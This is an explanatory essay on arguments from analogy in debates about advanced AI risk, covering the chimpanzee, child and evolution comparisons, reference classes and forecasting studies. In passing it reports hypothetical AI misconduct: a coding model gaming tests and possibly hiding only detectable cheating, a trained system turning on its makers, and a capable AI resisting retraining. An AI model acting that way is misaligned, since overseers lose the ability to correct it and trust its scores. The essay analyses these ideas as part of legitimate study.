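# Analogies in arguments about advanced AI: when they inform and when they mislead

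## What is an argument from analogy, and where is it used about AI?

An argument from analogy starts from two cases that are alike in some known respects and concludes that they are probably alike in a further one. Medical researchers reason this way when they expect a drug that worked in rats to work in people, and judges do so when they extend an old ruling to a new kind of dispute. Such arguments are common in debates about advanced AI, meaning systems that would match or outdo people at most intellectual work. Much of the debate concerns machines that nobody has built yet, and researchers only partly understand how existing ones work, so people draw analogies to things they know better. These include human evolution, chimpanzees, children, companies and atomic bombs, and some of the resulting conclusions contradict each other.

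Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI risk at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave a typical example in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours about how AI training can go wrong. She took the comparison from a podcast about art. Some people, including primatologists, have raised baby chimpanzees at home for years. In Cotra's telling, the chimp goes on neighbourhood walks and to the grocery store, and everyone loves it. Then one day something frightens it and it kills the person who was like its parent. She suggested that raising an AI might be similar, in that a careful upbringing may not count for much if the creature is fundamentally alien to you.

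Psychologists call the familiar case in such a comparison the base or source, and the other case the target (Gentner and Smith, *Analogical Reasoning*, 2012). A candidate inference is a new claim about the target that someone reaches by completing the pattern. Gentner and Smith give the example of comparing an electric circuit with a plumbing system. A student who knows that a narrow pipe restricts the flow of water may guess that a thin wire restricts the flow of current. Cotra's comparison has the same parts.

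- Source: a chimpanzee that grows up in a human household.
- Target: an AI system that a company is training.
- Shared features: people steer a young mind by encouraging some behaviour and discouraging the rest; they see what it does but have little idea why; it ends up far more powerful than it began.
- Inferred feature: it may turn on the people who raised it, however well they did the job.

An argument from analogy has this general form: the source has features F and also has G, the target has F, so the target probably has G. Because the conclusion does not follow by logic alone, the argument also needs the assumption that having F has something to do with having G. People who draw comparisons often leave this assumption unstated.

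A chimpanzee can be analogous to an AI system even though one is an animal and the other is a very long list of numbers. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as the same relations holding among different things, whether or not the things look alike. Here the relation is between keeper and kept. A difference does matter when it bears on the conclusion, and it is then usually called a disanalogy. Cotra's host, Rob Wiblin, raised one in the same interview when he doubted that AI models must think in an incomprehensibly alien way. Cotra largely agreed, since the models learn from human words and so probably pick up a human picture of the world. But she replied that a chimpanzee probably understands physical objects much as a person does, and that it is the chimpanzee's impulses that its keepers fail to share or understand. She kept the inference by resting it on alien motives instead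 of alien thinking in general.

### Explanations, pictures and evidence

People sometimes draw comparisons without arguing for anything. In January 2024 Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the future of AI and dislikes most of the analogies in the debate over its risks, distinguished three uses. A speaker may want to explain an unfamiliar idea, or to convey how a situation looks or feels to them. A speaker may also offer the source as a member of a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to yield a base rate, meaning how often the thing in question happened in such cases.

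Only a reference class supplies evidence, and one way to see why is to ask whether the comparison would work as well with an invented source. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned about fast machines by recalling the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to work and cannot stop it. The fable explains the worry perfectly well, and it would be silly to complain that no such broom existed. A base rate is different. If someone counted every chimpanzee that people had raised at home and worked out what share of them attacked their keepers, the figure would be real information about home-raised chimpanzees, and it would say something about AI to whatever extent AI systems belong in the same class. Imaginary chimpanzees have no attack rate. (Barnett thinks that even real cases make a weak argument until somebody has gone looking for all of them, including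 the ones that spoil the picture.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* draws a related distinction between using analogies in discovery, where they suggest ideas worth testing, and using them to justify a conclusion, though it adds that the two uses cannot be fully separated. This matters in practice because people regularly start treating explanations and pictures as evidence without deciding to.

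One problem is that listeners treat a vivid case as a guide to how likely something is, when it shows only that the thing is possible. If one chimpanzee kills a loving keeper, that proves good treatment does not guarantee good behaviour, but it is almost no evidence of how often good treatment fails, even among chimpanzees. Someone who hears the story will probably still come away with a feeling about the odds. The story also suggests details that the speaker never asserted and so does not have to defend, such as a sudden attack, a victim taken by surprise and a wild nature under the charm.

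Some experimental evidence suggests that metaphors can shift people's conclusions. LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a survey of AI metaphors by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, describes a 2011 experiment on attitudes to crime. Participants who read a description of crime as a "beast" tended to recommend tougher law enforcement, while those who read of a "virus" gave more weight to public-health-style measures. A majority of the virus group still preferred law and order, but it was a smaller majority than in the beast group. So a metaphor seems able to influence a judgement without determining it, roughly as one would expect if people treat it as weak evidence that they never examine.

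In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak calls metaphors valuable "intuition pumps" and says he often uses them in teaching and research. He sensibly distrusts articles that claim AI will certainly cause some outcome because it is just like some other thing. Cotra takes a similar view of her chimpanzee analogy. When Wiblin suggested that high-level pictures of this kind may drive people's disagreements, she answered that it was very important to state them openly and debate them, since she thought some were better than others. But she also called analogies "really leaky" and said the field desperately needed good empirical tests.

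### What people have compared AI with

Many of the best-known comparisons are alarming. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that has long warned about advanced AI, argues from human evolution that a trained AI may not want what its training selected for. Natural selection shaped our ancestors to spread their genes, yet people do not go about trying to do that. Other arguments use aliens to make the case for preparing early. In a 2014 article in The Independent, Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek asked whether humanity, on hearing that a superior alien civilisation would arrive in a few decades, would just offer to leave the lights on. Russell retold the story in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, where, as TIME recounts, the aliens send an email and get an out-of-office reply. The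 comparison requires only that the aliens be more capable than people and on their way, whatever their character.

Some arguments use companies as an example of a group whose goals differ from those of its members. Cotra observed that the Coca-Cola Corporation often pursues goals that are not a simple average of its members' goals. In *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, a podcast interview for Aventine, Russell used corporate tax lawyers to argue that rules will not contain a capable system with the wrong aim. Governments have been writing tax law for thousands of years, and lawyers keep finding ways around it. Nuclear analogies are used to support several different claims. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that an AI takeover would be like a nuclear war in that everyone would lose, which gives rivals a reason to cooperate. Russell uses the history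 of nuclear physics as a lesson about forecasting. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, gave a speech dismissing the release of atomic energy as moonshine. Leo Szilard read a report of the speech the next morning and thought of the nuclear chain reaction on a walk afterwards.

Other comparisons make AI seem less dangerous or less capable. Wiblin supposed that people who see no danger are thinking of tools, such as a toaster or Google Maps, and reason that no tool has ever run amok. Russell reports that some sceptics say calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not destroyed the world, an argument he thinks a five-year-old could see through. The phrase "stochastic parrot" suggests that a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, repeats what it has read with some randomness and no understanding. Russell told CNN (2023) that he thought there was more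 to the models than that, though he could not say how much more.

Some analogies are hopeful. Russell expects general-purpose AI to resemble electricity, a utility that anyone can use cheaply. He recalls that rival manufacturers of electrical goods worked together on safety standards because a customer electrocuted by a hair dryer was bad for all of them. Cotra described colleagues who compare AI to a child. Their story has mostly the same structure as the chimpanzee's but the opposite ending. The child sometimes gets away with sneaking sweets but usually gets caught, and grows up with a general sense that honesty is good, which lasts after the parents can no longer enforce it.

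*The Mirror and the Black Box* (2026), a paper on metaphors for generative AI, argues that the choice among these comparisons has practical effects, because whether people think of a calculator or a collaborator helps determine whether they trust the system too much or use it too little. Some comparisons also fit the facts better than others, and the relevant facts are mostly about how the system is made. Cotra objected to the Google Maps comparison for this kind of reason. Programmers decided what Google Maps should do and wrote code to do it, but nobody makes a language model that way.

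### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units, loosely inspired by nerve cells, that pass numbers to one another along connections. The adjustable strengths of these connections are the network's parameters. Russell compared a network, for CNN, to a chain-link fence in which every link can be adjusted, changing what comes out at the far end. A fence with a trillion links would cover about 500 square miles.

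In a language model, text goes in and a prediction of the next word comes out. (Strictly, the units are often fragments of words.) The first stage of training, pretraining, consists of practice at this one task on an enormous body of text; Russell spoke of 20 or 30 trillion words. The method is gradient descent. The computer takes a batch of text, compares the network's predictions with the words that actually came next, and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. It then works out, for every parameter, which direction of change would reduce the loss, and moves each parameter slightly that way:

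θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, and η for the step size. The gradient, ∇L(θ), is how fast the loss would rise as each parameter increased, so subtracting η times the gradient from θ lowers the loss if η is small enough. The computer repeats this a vast number of times. Engineers choose the data, the loss and the layout of the network, but not the individual parameters, and nobody can tell what the network has learned just by looking at them.

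A model that has only been pretrained is awkward to use. Cotra explained that if you ask it why the sky is blue, it may answer with more questions of the same kind, because questions on the internet often come in lists. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. People may provide the scores, but they can read only a tiny fraction of the output, so developers usually train a second network to predict human ratings and use it to score the rest. They can also score some work automatically, for example by running a program the model has written. The adjustments in this stage, too, are typically made by gradient descent or a close variant. Russell summarized training on human feedback as "Good dog!"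 and "Bad dog!", an analogy that is useful as an explanation.

Training is the period in which the parameters change. In deployment, when people use the system, the parameters normally stay fixed, although the model still responds to whatever is in the conversation. Users will eventually give it inputs unlike any it met in training, and generalisation is how it behaves on those inputs. High scores in training do not guarantee good generalisation. Russell described image classifiers that reached 98 percent accuracy on a standard test. Researchers at MIT examined what the programs were using and found that, in many cases, recognition worked just as well from a few pixels around the border of the picture, with the object itself cut out. The networks had learned which backgrounds go with which objects, which was enough to solve the task they were given.

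Misalignment means that a system pursues something other than what its developers intended. Cotra's example was a model whose job is to write code that passes a set of tests. It looks up the tests, writes code that handles only those cases, and earns a reward. When the developers notice and penalise it, it stops. It may have acquired an aversion to cheating, or it may have learned to avoid only the cheating that people can detect. Either way, it would behave the same whenever the developers check, so they cannot tell from its scores which has happened.

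### Selection and learning in living things

Two biological processes can be compared with this. One is natural selection, which works on populations and has no goal or foresight. Organisms differ, some of the differences are heritable, and the heritable traits of organisms that leave more descendants become more common in later generations.

Inclusive genetic fitness is how successfully an organism's genes spread, counting the copies its relatives carry as well as those it passes to its own offspring. The biologist W. D. Hamilton expressed the consequence as a rule: a gene for helping a relative tends to spread when rb > c, where r is how closely the two are related, b is the number of extra offspring the relative has, and c is the number the helper gives up. For full siblings r is one half, so a gene for helping a sibling tends to spread if the sibling gains more than two offspring for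 each one the helper gives up.

Within-lifetime learning is what one brain learns between birth and death. Experience changes the strengths of the connections between nerve cells, so a child can pick up a language, a fear of wasps or a sense of fairness in a few years with no change to the genome. The genome supplies the brain's rough initial plan, its ways of learning, and the things it finds pleasant or painful. Selection alters genomes over thousands of generations, according to how the resulting animals fare. A neural network's parameters could correspond either to a genome or to the connections in a single brain. Soares's argument from evolution compares them to the genome, while people who liken training to bringing up a child compare them to the brain's connections.

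## What makes an argument from analogy strong or weak?

Any two things are alike in endless ways, and most of those likenesses have no bearing on the question at hand, so counting resemblances will not settle whether a network's parameters are more like a genome or more like the connections in a brain. The Stanford entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "is the same colour as" among swans has the same logic as "is the same length as" among lines. For example, if either relation holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that lines of the same length do too.

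A closer match can even weaken an argument from analogy. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is freezing today, so it resembles Antarctica more than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* explains that the argument is nonetheless weaker for present-day Mars than for ancient Mars, because cold makes life less likely. An argument's strength depends on how the similarities bear on its conclusion, and philosophers disagree about how to judge that.

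### Are there people on the Moon?

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse laid out analogies as tables in her 1966 book *Models and Analogies in Science*. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) reproduces her simplest table, which could be used to consider whether there are people on the Moon.

| Earth | Moon | Hesse's term |
|---|---|---|
| spherical | spherical | positive analogy (a known similarity) |
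| atmosphere | no atmosphere | negative analogy (a known difference) |
| humans | ? | neutral analogy (not yet known either way) |

Horizontal relations run across the table and are similarities or differences between the two bodies. Vertical relations run down a column and connect the features of one body, usually as cause and effect. Hesse required a good argument to meet three conditions. It must start from similarities that people can observe, those similarities must be causally connected in the source to the feature that the argument carries over, and the target must not be known to lack anything essential. The Moon is visibly round, so the argument meets the first condition. It fails the second because being round does not cause a planet to have people on it, and it fails the third because air helps make human life possible and the Moon has none.

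Paul Bartha, who also wrote the Stanford entry, thinks these conditions are on the right track but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, among them its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metal. Metal points attracted the fluid, so he guessed that they would attract lightning. This was a good argument even though Franklin knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this one, only that they went together. Whether a difference is essential also depends on what one is arguing. Among rectangles with a given perimeter, the square encloses the most area, which is a good reason to guess that among boxes with a given surface area, the cube encloses the most volume. The argument is good even though a box's third dimension sounds like an essential difference.

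Bartha's own account requires a clear link, within the source, between the shared features and the feature to be inferred. This link can be a cause, a mathematical proof or a strong correlation. There must also be reason to think that the same kind of link could hold in the target, with no known difference that would break it. On Earth, the obvious link is that people breathe air, which the Moon lacks. Roundness, the only similarity in the table, has no such link to people. Adding more similarities, such as gravity, rock and daylight, would not help an advocate who cannot answer this objection.

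John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that any general test can separate strong analogies from weak ones. He argues that simple rules allow bad arguments, and that philosophers who refine the rules never finish, because someone still has to use judgement at the crucial point. In his view, each inference depends on a particular fact about the things in question, which he calls the fact of analogy. When the question is whether people live on the Moon, a relevant fact is that human bodies need oxygen wherever they are. Since the Moon has no air, nobody lives there without bringing oxygen, and this conclusion doesn't depend on comparing the Moon with the Earth.

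Norton's own example, about the Moon, is a successful analogy. In 1610 Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the Moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. They grew and then merged with the bright part, just as peaks on Earth catch the morning sun before the plains do. He concluded that the Moon has mountains. He used the points' distance from the edge of the sunlight, and the geometry of triangles, to calculate that the highest rose about four miles, which compares well with modern measurements. The inference relied on straight rays of sunlight casting shadows, so any uneven body turning in the light would have served as well as the Earth did. Norton suggests a person's head turning towards a lantern, where the tip of the nose lights up first.

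Comparing the Moon to the Earth can also lead to a bad inference, since some dark areas of the Moon look like seas but contain no water. So it makes little sense to ask how good an analogy the Earth is for the Moon without saying which inference it is meant to support. Similarly, when physicists in the 1930s treated the nucleus of an atom as a drop of liquid, the model predicted well when a nucleus becomes unstable enough to split, but predicted its energy levels badly. Norton notes that John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed the similarities and differences between drops and nuclei in their textbook on nuclear physics. They derived predictions from the model and compared them with experiments, rather than trying to weigh one list against the other.

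Bartha objects that Norton's advice to rely on the fact covering both cases works only where that fact is already plain. When the fact is in dispute, the advice doesn't help us decide whether to take the analogy seriously. This seems to be true of AI, since Cotra and her critics disagree largely about whether careful training tends to fail in powerful minds of every kind. Norton would presumably reply that they should find out whether it does. Bartha's tests are still useful for deciding what to investigate, because they focus on one link and the differences that could break it.

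How strong an analogy needs to be also depends on the conclusion. Darwin wrote in a letter that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable only in "some very slight degree", which was enough to justify trying the hypothesis on a large number of facts. Bartha distinguishes arguments that raise the probability of a claim from arguments that it deserves investigation. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) describes a further use, the "generative" analogy, which supplies a way of doing research. Doctors often do not know how a drug works but can establish through clinical trials that it works. Machine-learning systems are similarly opaque, so researchers might test them with procedures borrowed from medicine. A generative analogy succeeds if the borrowed method proves fruitful, even if the analogy predicts nothing about how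 the systems will behave.

### Evidence as a ratio

When someone does use an analogy to predict, probability theory offers a more exact test. Let H be the claim about AI and E the outcome in the source. The likelihood ratio is

LR = P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The ratio measures how much more probable the source's outcome is if the claim about AI is true than if it is false. Multiplying the old odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio well above 1 means the outcome supports the claim, a ratio below 1 means it counts against the claim, and a ratio of exactly 1 means it is not evidence either way.

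A claim about AI can affect the probability of something a chimpanzee does if some more general fact would affect both. Let H be the claim that careful training often fails to make a powerful AI safe, and let E be the event that a randomly chosen home-raised chimpanzee ends up attacking its keeper. If H is true, one reason might be that upbringing has little influence on any strong and alien mind, in which case chimpanzee attacks would be more likely too.

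Suppose, using invented numbers, that E has a probability of 60 percent if H is true and 30 percent if H is false, a ratio of 2. Someone who began by giving H a probability of 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, should move to odds of 2 to 4, a probability of about 33 percent. That is a real change, but smaller than the one the story tends to produce in a listener.

Now suppose researchers discover that a surge of hormones at adulthood explains these attacks completely. It makes an attack 90 percent likely, whatever is true of upbringing in other kinds of mind. AI systems have no hormones. The probability of E is then 90 percent if H is true and 90 percent if H is false, the ratio is 1, and the probability of H goes back to 20 percent. This is screening off: the known cause of the outcome in the source is absent from the target, so the outcome stops being evidence about the target. (Quintin Pope,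 an AI researcher, uses this reasoning against an argument from the rise of human culture.)

Screening off removes one reason to worry about AI, but it does not make AI any safer. Other reasons remain, including the possibility that something else produces the same outcome in AI. Screening off is also a matter of degree, because people are seldom certain they have found the whole cause. For someone who is 80 percent confident in the hormone explanation and otherwise keeps the earlier figures, the probability of E is 84 percent if H is true and 78 percent if H is false.

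- If H is true: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84
- If H is false: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

The ratio is about 1.08, which raises the probability of H from 20 percent to about 21 percent. The analogy still supports H, but only very slightly.

Finding the cause can also strengthen an analogy. Suppose chimpanzees attack because their keepers reward good behaviour without being able to see the motives behind it. AI developers are in much the same position. The probability of the evidence might then be 80 percent if H is true and 20 percent if H is false, a ratio of 4, which raises the probability of H from 20 percent to 50 percent. To weaken the analogy, a critic therefore has to find a difference that affects this cause, rather than an unrelated one such as chimpanzees having fur.

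Nobody can measure these probabilities for advanced AI, and people who disagree about AI will probably disagree about the probabilities too. The arithmetic is useful mainly because, to do it, they have to explain why the source turned out as it did and whether the same cause operates in the target.

### The chimpanzee and the golden retriever

So far, the chimpanzee has been picked at random. In debates, people choose their examples, and this can make an example worthless even when everything about it is true.

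Suppose that either three or seven of ten comparable cases went badly. In both situations, a speaker who wants to alarm an audience can cite a bad case, and one who wants to reassure it can cite a good one. The alarming speaker is certain to cite a bad case either way, so hearing it doesn't help the audience tell the two situations apart, and the likelihood ratio is 1. If someone had instead drawn one case at random and it was bad, the ratio would have been 70 to 30, or about 2.3, even if it was the same case with the same gruesome details.

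The problem gets worse when there are more cases to choose from. If each case has a 3 percent chance of going badly, a speaker who can search a hundred independent cases has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that went badly (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

A hand-picked case can still show that something is possible, and Barnett grants that Cotra's analogy does this for misalignment. But he asks why she chose a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been equally valid, and he suspects that the retriever would have undermined her general thesis.

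One reply to Barnett was that the interview did offer an alternative to the chimpanzee analogy, by comparing AI to tools such as Google Maps. This is a fair defence of the conversation, and Cotra did not claim to have considered every animal comparison. But Barnett answered that hardly any informed optimist in 2024 thought of AI as that kind of tool. A speaker who chooses both the example and the alternative can still make the example look better than it is. The retriever would have been a harder test because it shares much more with the chimpanzee and normally turns out well. It too is an animal with a mind of its own, and people raise it from infancy by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest.

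Comparing AI to a retriever to reassure people is no better as evidence than comparing it to a chimpanzee to frighten them. The two examples are more informative together, because we can ask why the animals behave differently. An obvious possible reason is that people have bred dogs, but not chimpanzees, for many generations to live with them. Whether AI training resembles only upbringing or also breeding is a question about mechanisms, and there is evidence on it.

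### Do analogies improve forecasts?

In his 1992 book *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined American decisions about Vietnam in 1965. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) reports his conclusion that most decisions early in the war rested on forecasts derived from analogies. Khong's subtitle names Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu. Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938, suggests standing firm, but Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954, suggests staying out. Khong's conclusion is about how much officials relied on analogies, and it doesn't establish whether they would have forecast any better without them.

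Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, suspected that people usually look for an analogy that supports their forecast and then stop. Their example is an oil refinery that the US Environmental Protection Agency approved in Eastport, Maine. Officials relied on the record of Milford Haven in Britain, which they considered the most comparable site, and looked for no others. Critics pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later a supertanker ran aground near there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

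To test whether a more disciplined search for analogies would help, Green and Armstrong wrote short descriptions of eight real conflicts, disguising them where necessary. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between neighbouring countries over water. Each description came with three to six possible outcomes. Some experts just predicted what would happen. Others first described as many similar conflicts as they could, listed similarities and differences, rated each conflict's similarity to the target from 0 to 10, and said which of the possible outcomes it matched. Green and Armstrong then used a rule they had fixed beforehand: the forecast was the outcome matched by the analogy the expert had rated most similar.

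| Source of the forecast | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Experts' own predictions after listing analogies | 42% |
| The fixed rule, applied to experts' analogies | 46% |
| The rule, where the expert gave two or more analogies | 56% |
| The rule, where the expert also had direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), the journal version of the study, gives the same main figures. The rule beat unaided judgement in seven of the eight conflicts, all except the nurses' dispute. In 22 cases, experts made predictions that contradicted their own analogies. Only 25 percent of those predictions were right, whereas the rule would have been right 45 percent of the time.

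The study also gives reasons not to trust a feeling of expertise. Specialists with five or more years in conflict management benefited slightly less from the method than those with less experience. *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a press release from the operations research society INFORMS, reports that in related research on unaided experts, high-confidence forecasts were right 28 percent of the time and low-confidence ones 41 percent.

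These results are encouraging but not very secure. The study covered only eight conflicts, and the 60 percent figure comes from 23 forecasts. The main comparison was significant at p = 0.04, but on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the expected direction. Green and Armstrong also did not assign experts to the methods at random. People who can recall several similar conflicts may know more about conflicts in general, and their accuracy may come from that knowledge more than from listing analogies. Earlier evidence was thin and mixed. One structured method of using analogies forecast sales during promotions no better than an expert buyer did. In another study, students who thought of analogous situations gave less over-optimistic estimates of when they would finish an assignment.

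Applying this to AI takes some care because the experts were forecasting disputes between people. There have been thousands of such disputes, and some of the experts had lived through similar ones, but nobody has lived through the arrival of machines that outdo people at most intellectual work. The experiments lend some support to searching widely and committing to a rule in advance, but they cannot show that any particular analogy for AI is accurate.

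### Which cases belong on the list?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked with a team on a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. He asked the members how long they would need to prepare a proposal for the Ministry of Education, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then he asked one of them, who had long experience with such projects, to think about similar teams. The man said that about 40 percent of them had given up and that none of the rest had finished in less than seven years. He added that the present team was probably below average, and the project ended up taking eight years.

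Green and Armstrong retell this story, which shows a reference class working as it should. The colleague knew about the other teams when he gave his own estimate but did not use that knowledge. Once he described them, nobody seems to have doubted that they were the right comparison.

People doubt this in the case of advanced AI, which would be a new technology and might also be something like a new species. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1 in 20 major technologies led to a catastrophe, and that 4 in 5 arrivals of a more capable species ended badly for the species already there. The first class gives a base rate of 5 percent and the second gives 80 percent. Averaging them gives 42.5 percent, but someone who puts nine-tenths of the weight on technologies gets 12.5 percent. The answer depends mostly on the weights, and the historical record doesn't provide them. People in the AI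 debate call the resulting back-and-forth "reference class tennis", because each side responds to the other's reference class with a different one that suits its own case.

The problem remains with a narrower class, which contains cases that are more like the target but fewer of them. A class narrow enough to fit advanced AI perfectly would be empty. A broad class has many cases, but it is easier to object that they are irrelevant.

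The usual remedy is to list all the candidate analogies before using any of them. In outline, Green and Armstrong recommend that at least five experts write down as many analogies as they can before considering how similar each one is to the target. The experts then rate the similarities, and the rule for turning those ratings into a forecast should be set before they start rating. To describe the target, Green and Armstrong suggest getting advice from either unbiased experts or experts with opposing biases. Unbiased experts may be hard to find in an argument about AI, so following this advice would mean letting both Cotra and Barnett add to the list.

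Someone who lists analogies still has to judge how similar each case is, and Green and Armstrong's results suggest that this step matters. When they pooled all 210 analogies that had ratings and outcomes, using four different methods, accuracy was 39 or 40 percent, compared with 46 percent when they relied on each expert's closest match. So a long list is probably more useful for finding a good comparison than for averaging over bad ones. It also makes omissions easier to see. A list of animals that people raise from infancy would have to include wolves, horses and parrots along with the chimpanzee and the retriever, and anyone arguing from just one would have to explain why it is the closest to AI.

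## Does human evolution show that AI will not want what it was trained for?

Natural selection favoured ancestors whose genes spread, yet people enjoy sweet food whether or not it nourishes them, and they have sex with contraception. Very few people who learn about inclusive genetic fitness try to maximise their own. Soares and others conclude that developers could likewise train an AI for one thing and get a system that wants something else.

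In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out that nobody had the idea of natural selection until less than two centuries ago, and that inclusive genetic fitness is a subtler idea still. Our ancestors could not have aimed at fitness. Instead, they had appetites and attachments that tended to spread their genes under the conditions of the time.

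Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the argument a more exact form. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on some objective it represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. Plants are mostly like bottle caps in this respect, while human brains do search. Gradient descent is an optimizer too, since it searches through settings of the parameters for ones that reduce the loss. If it produced a network that also searches, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer, there would be two objectives, and they could differ:

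θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the parameters, π for a policy (a way of choosing actions), and E for the average over training situations. "Argmax" means the choice that makes the expression after it as large as possible. O_base is the objective that training uses to score the network, and O_mesa is the network's own objective. Training picks parameters by how well the resulting actions score on O_base. O_mesa affects the score only through those actions, so two networks with different objectives get the same score if they act alike in training.

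In the human case, O_base is genetic fitness and O_mesa is whatever a person wants. Hubinger and colleagues also explain why the two might differ. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain avoids stubbing its toe without this reasoning. Food, company and freedom from pain were much easier to pursue than fitness, and for early humans they correlated with it fairly well.

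Hubinger and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they did not expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny, but offered it as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely more heavily on the evolution analogy in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". *IABIED Book Review* (2026) recounts the chapter's story of two aliens who try to predict what humans will want once they have evolved. One expects people to eat only what nourishes them and to have sex only to produce children. The other expects a variety of drives that merely go along with reproduction, and it turns out to be right. For example, people now sweeten food with sucralose, which has no calories.

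The chapter then describes Mink, an invented chatbot that a company trains to delight users so that it can charge them more. Mink ends up wanting whatever produced delightful conversation during training. Once it is powerful enough to arrange the world to suit itself, it may prefer strings of gibberish to anything a person would say. No user ever typed such strings, so training never penalized this preference, just as our ancestors never encountered sucralose. Retraining might not fix the problem, because a capable system would have a reason to resist it. The reviewer compares such a system to the many people who would refuse a treatment that made them care only about their genetic fitness.

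### Three conclusions

People use the human case to support at least three conclusions, which differ greatly in strength.

- It is possible for a system to want something other than what its training rewarded.
- The training signal alone does not settle what the system will want.
- A good match is extremely improbable. In Yudkowsky and Soares's words, the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

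Humans show that such a mismatch is possible under natural selection. The *IABIED Book Review* describes a small example from AI. In 2022, researchers trained an agent on a video game, CoinRun, in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end and rarely collected it.

The claim about the training signal is also sound, and it hardly depends on the evolution analogy. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching the door of a maze, where every door happens to be red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same reward, however long they train in these mazes. They behave differently only in a maze with a blue door and a red object somewhere else.

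What a network learns depends on its architecture, its starting parameters and the kinds of solution that gradient descent tends to reach, as well as on the training signal. Someone who understood all of these might predict the result quite well, even though the training signal alone does not settle it. Developers can also change the data. If they paint the doors many colours, a preference for red no longer earns a perfect score. Other ambiguities will remain, since no training set includes everything a system could meet, but how much they matter is an empirical question.

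### Did evolution have a target to miss?

Some critics object that evolution never wanted anything, so humans cannot have gone against its wishes. This is true, but gradient descent has no wishes either. Both processes keep what does well by some criterion, and we can ask whether the resulting human or AI cares about that criterion without assuming that anybody intended it.

The objection does show a limit of the analogy, however. AI developers have intentions and act on them. They choose the training data and the loss, look at what the system does, and change course if they dislike it. Nobody did this for our ancestors, so human evolution is little evidence of how well such steering works.

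The researcher Kaj Sotala makes the less obvious objection that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not itself what is being selected for. He imagines a breeder with 100 moths, of which 36 are light, 48 are intermediate and 16 are dark. One variant of a gene makes moths light and another makes them dark, and intermediate moths carry one copy of each. The breeder likes light moths, so she lets all of those breed, along with three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. The light variant's share rises from 60 to 67.5 percent. We can calculate that the light variant had the higher fitness, but it would be odd to say that she was breeding for fitness rather than for colour.

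The traits that natural selection favours also keep changing. Soot from the Industrial Revolution gave dark peppered moths an advantage, and light moths regained it as the air became cleaner. Sotala therefore thinks that an AI with one fixed training objective should match that objective much better than humans match fitness, which was never fixed in that sense.

One reply is that some AI training looks similar. A program that learns the board game Go by playing against copies of itself may win early on with a trick that fails once its opponents learn the defence. The favoured tactic changes, but training rewards winning throughout. In the same way, colour helped the moths only because it helped them survive. Sotala answers that the Go program's reward always pushed it directly towards winning positions, whereas selection left humans with a mixture of drives, some only loosely connected with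 having children.

Sotala seems to be right about the Go program. But developers reward a language model for several things, first for predicting text and then for pleasing human raters, passing automatic tests and perhaps much else. This mixture may be closer to the human one than his optimistic comparison implies.

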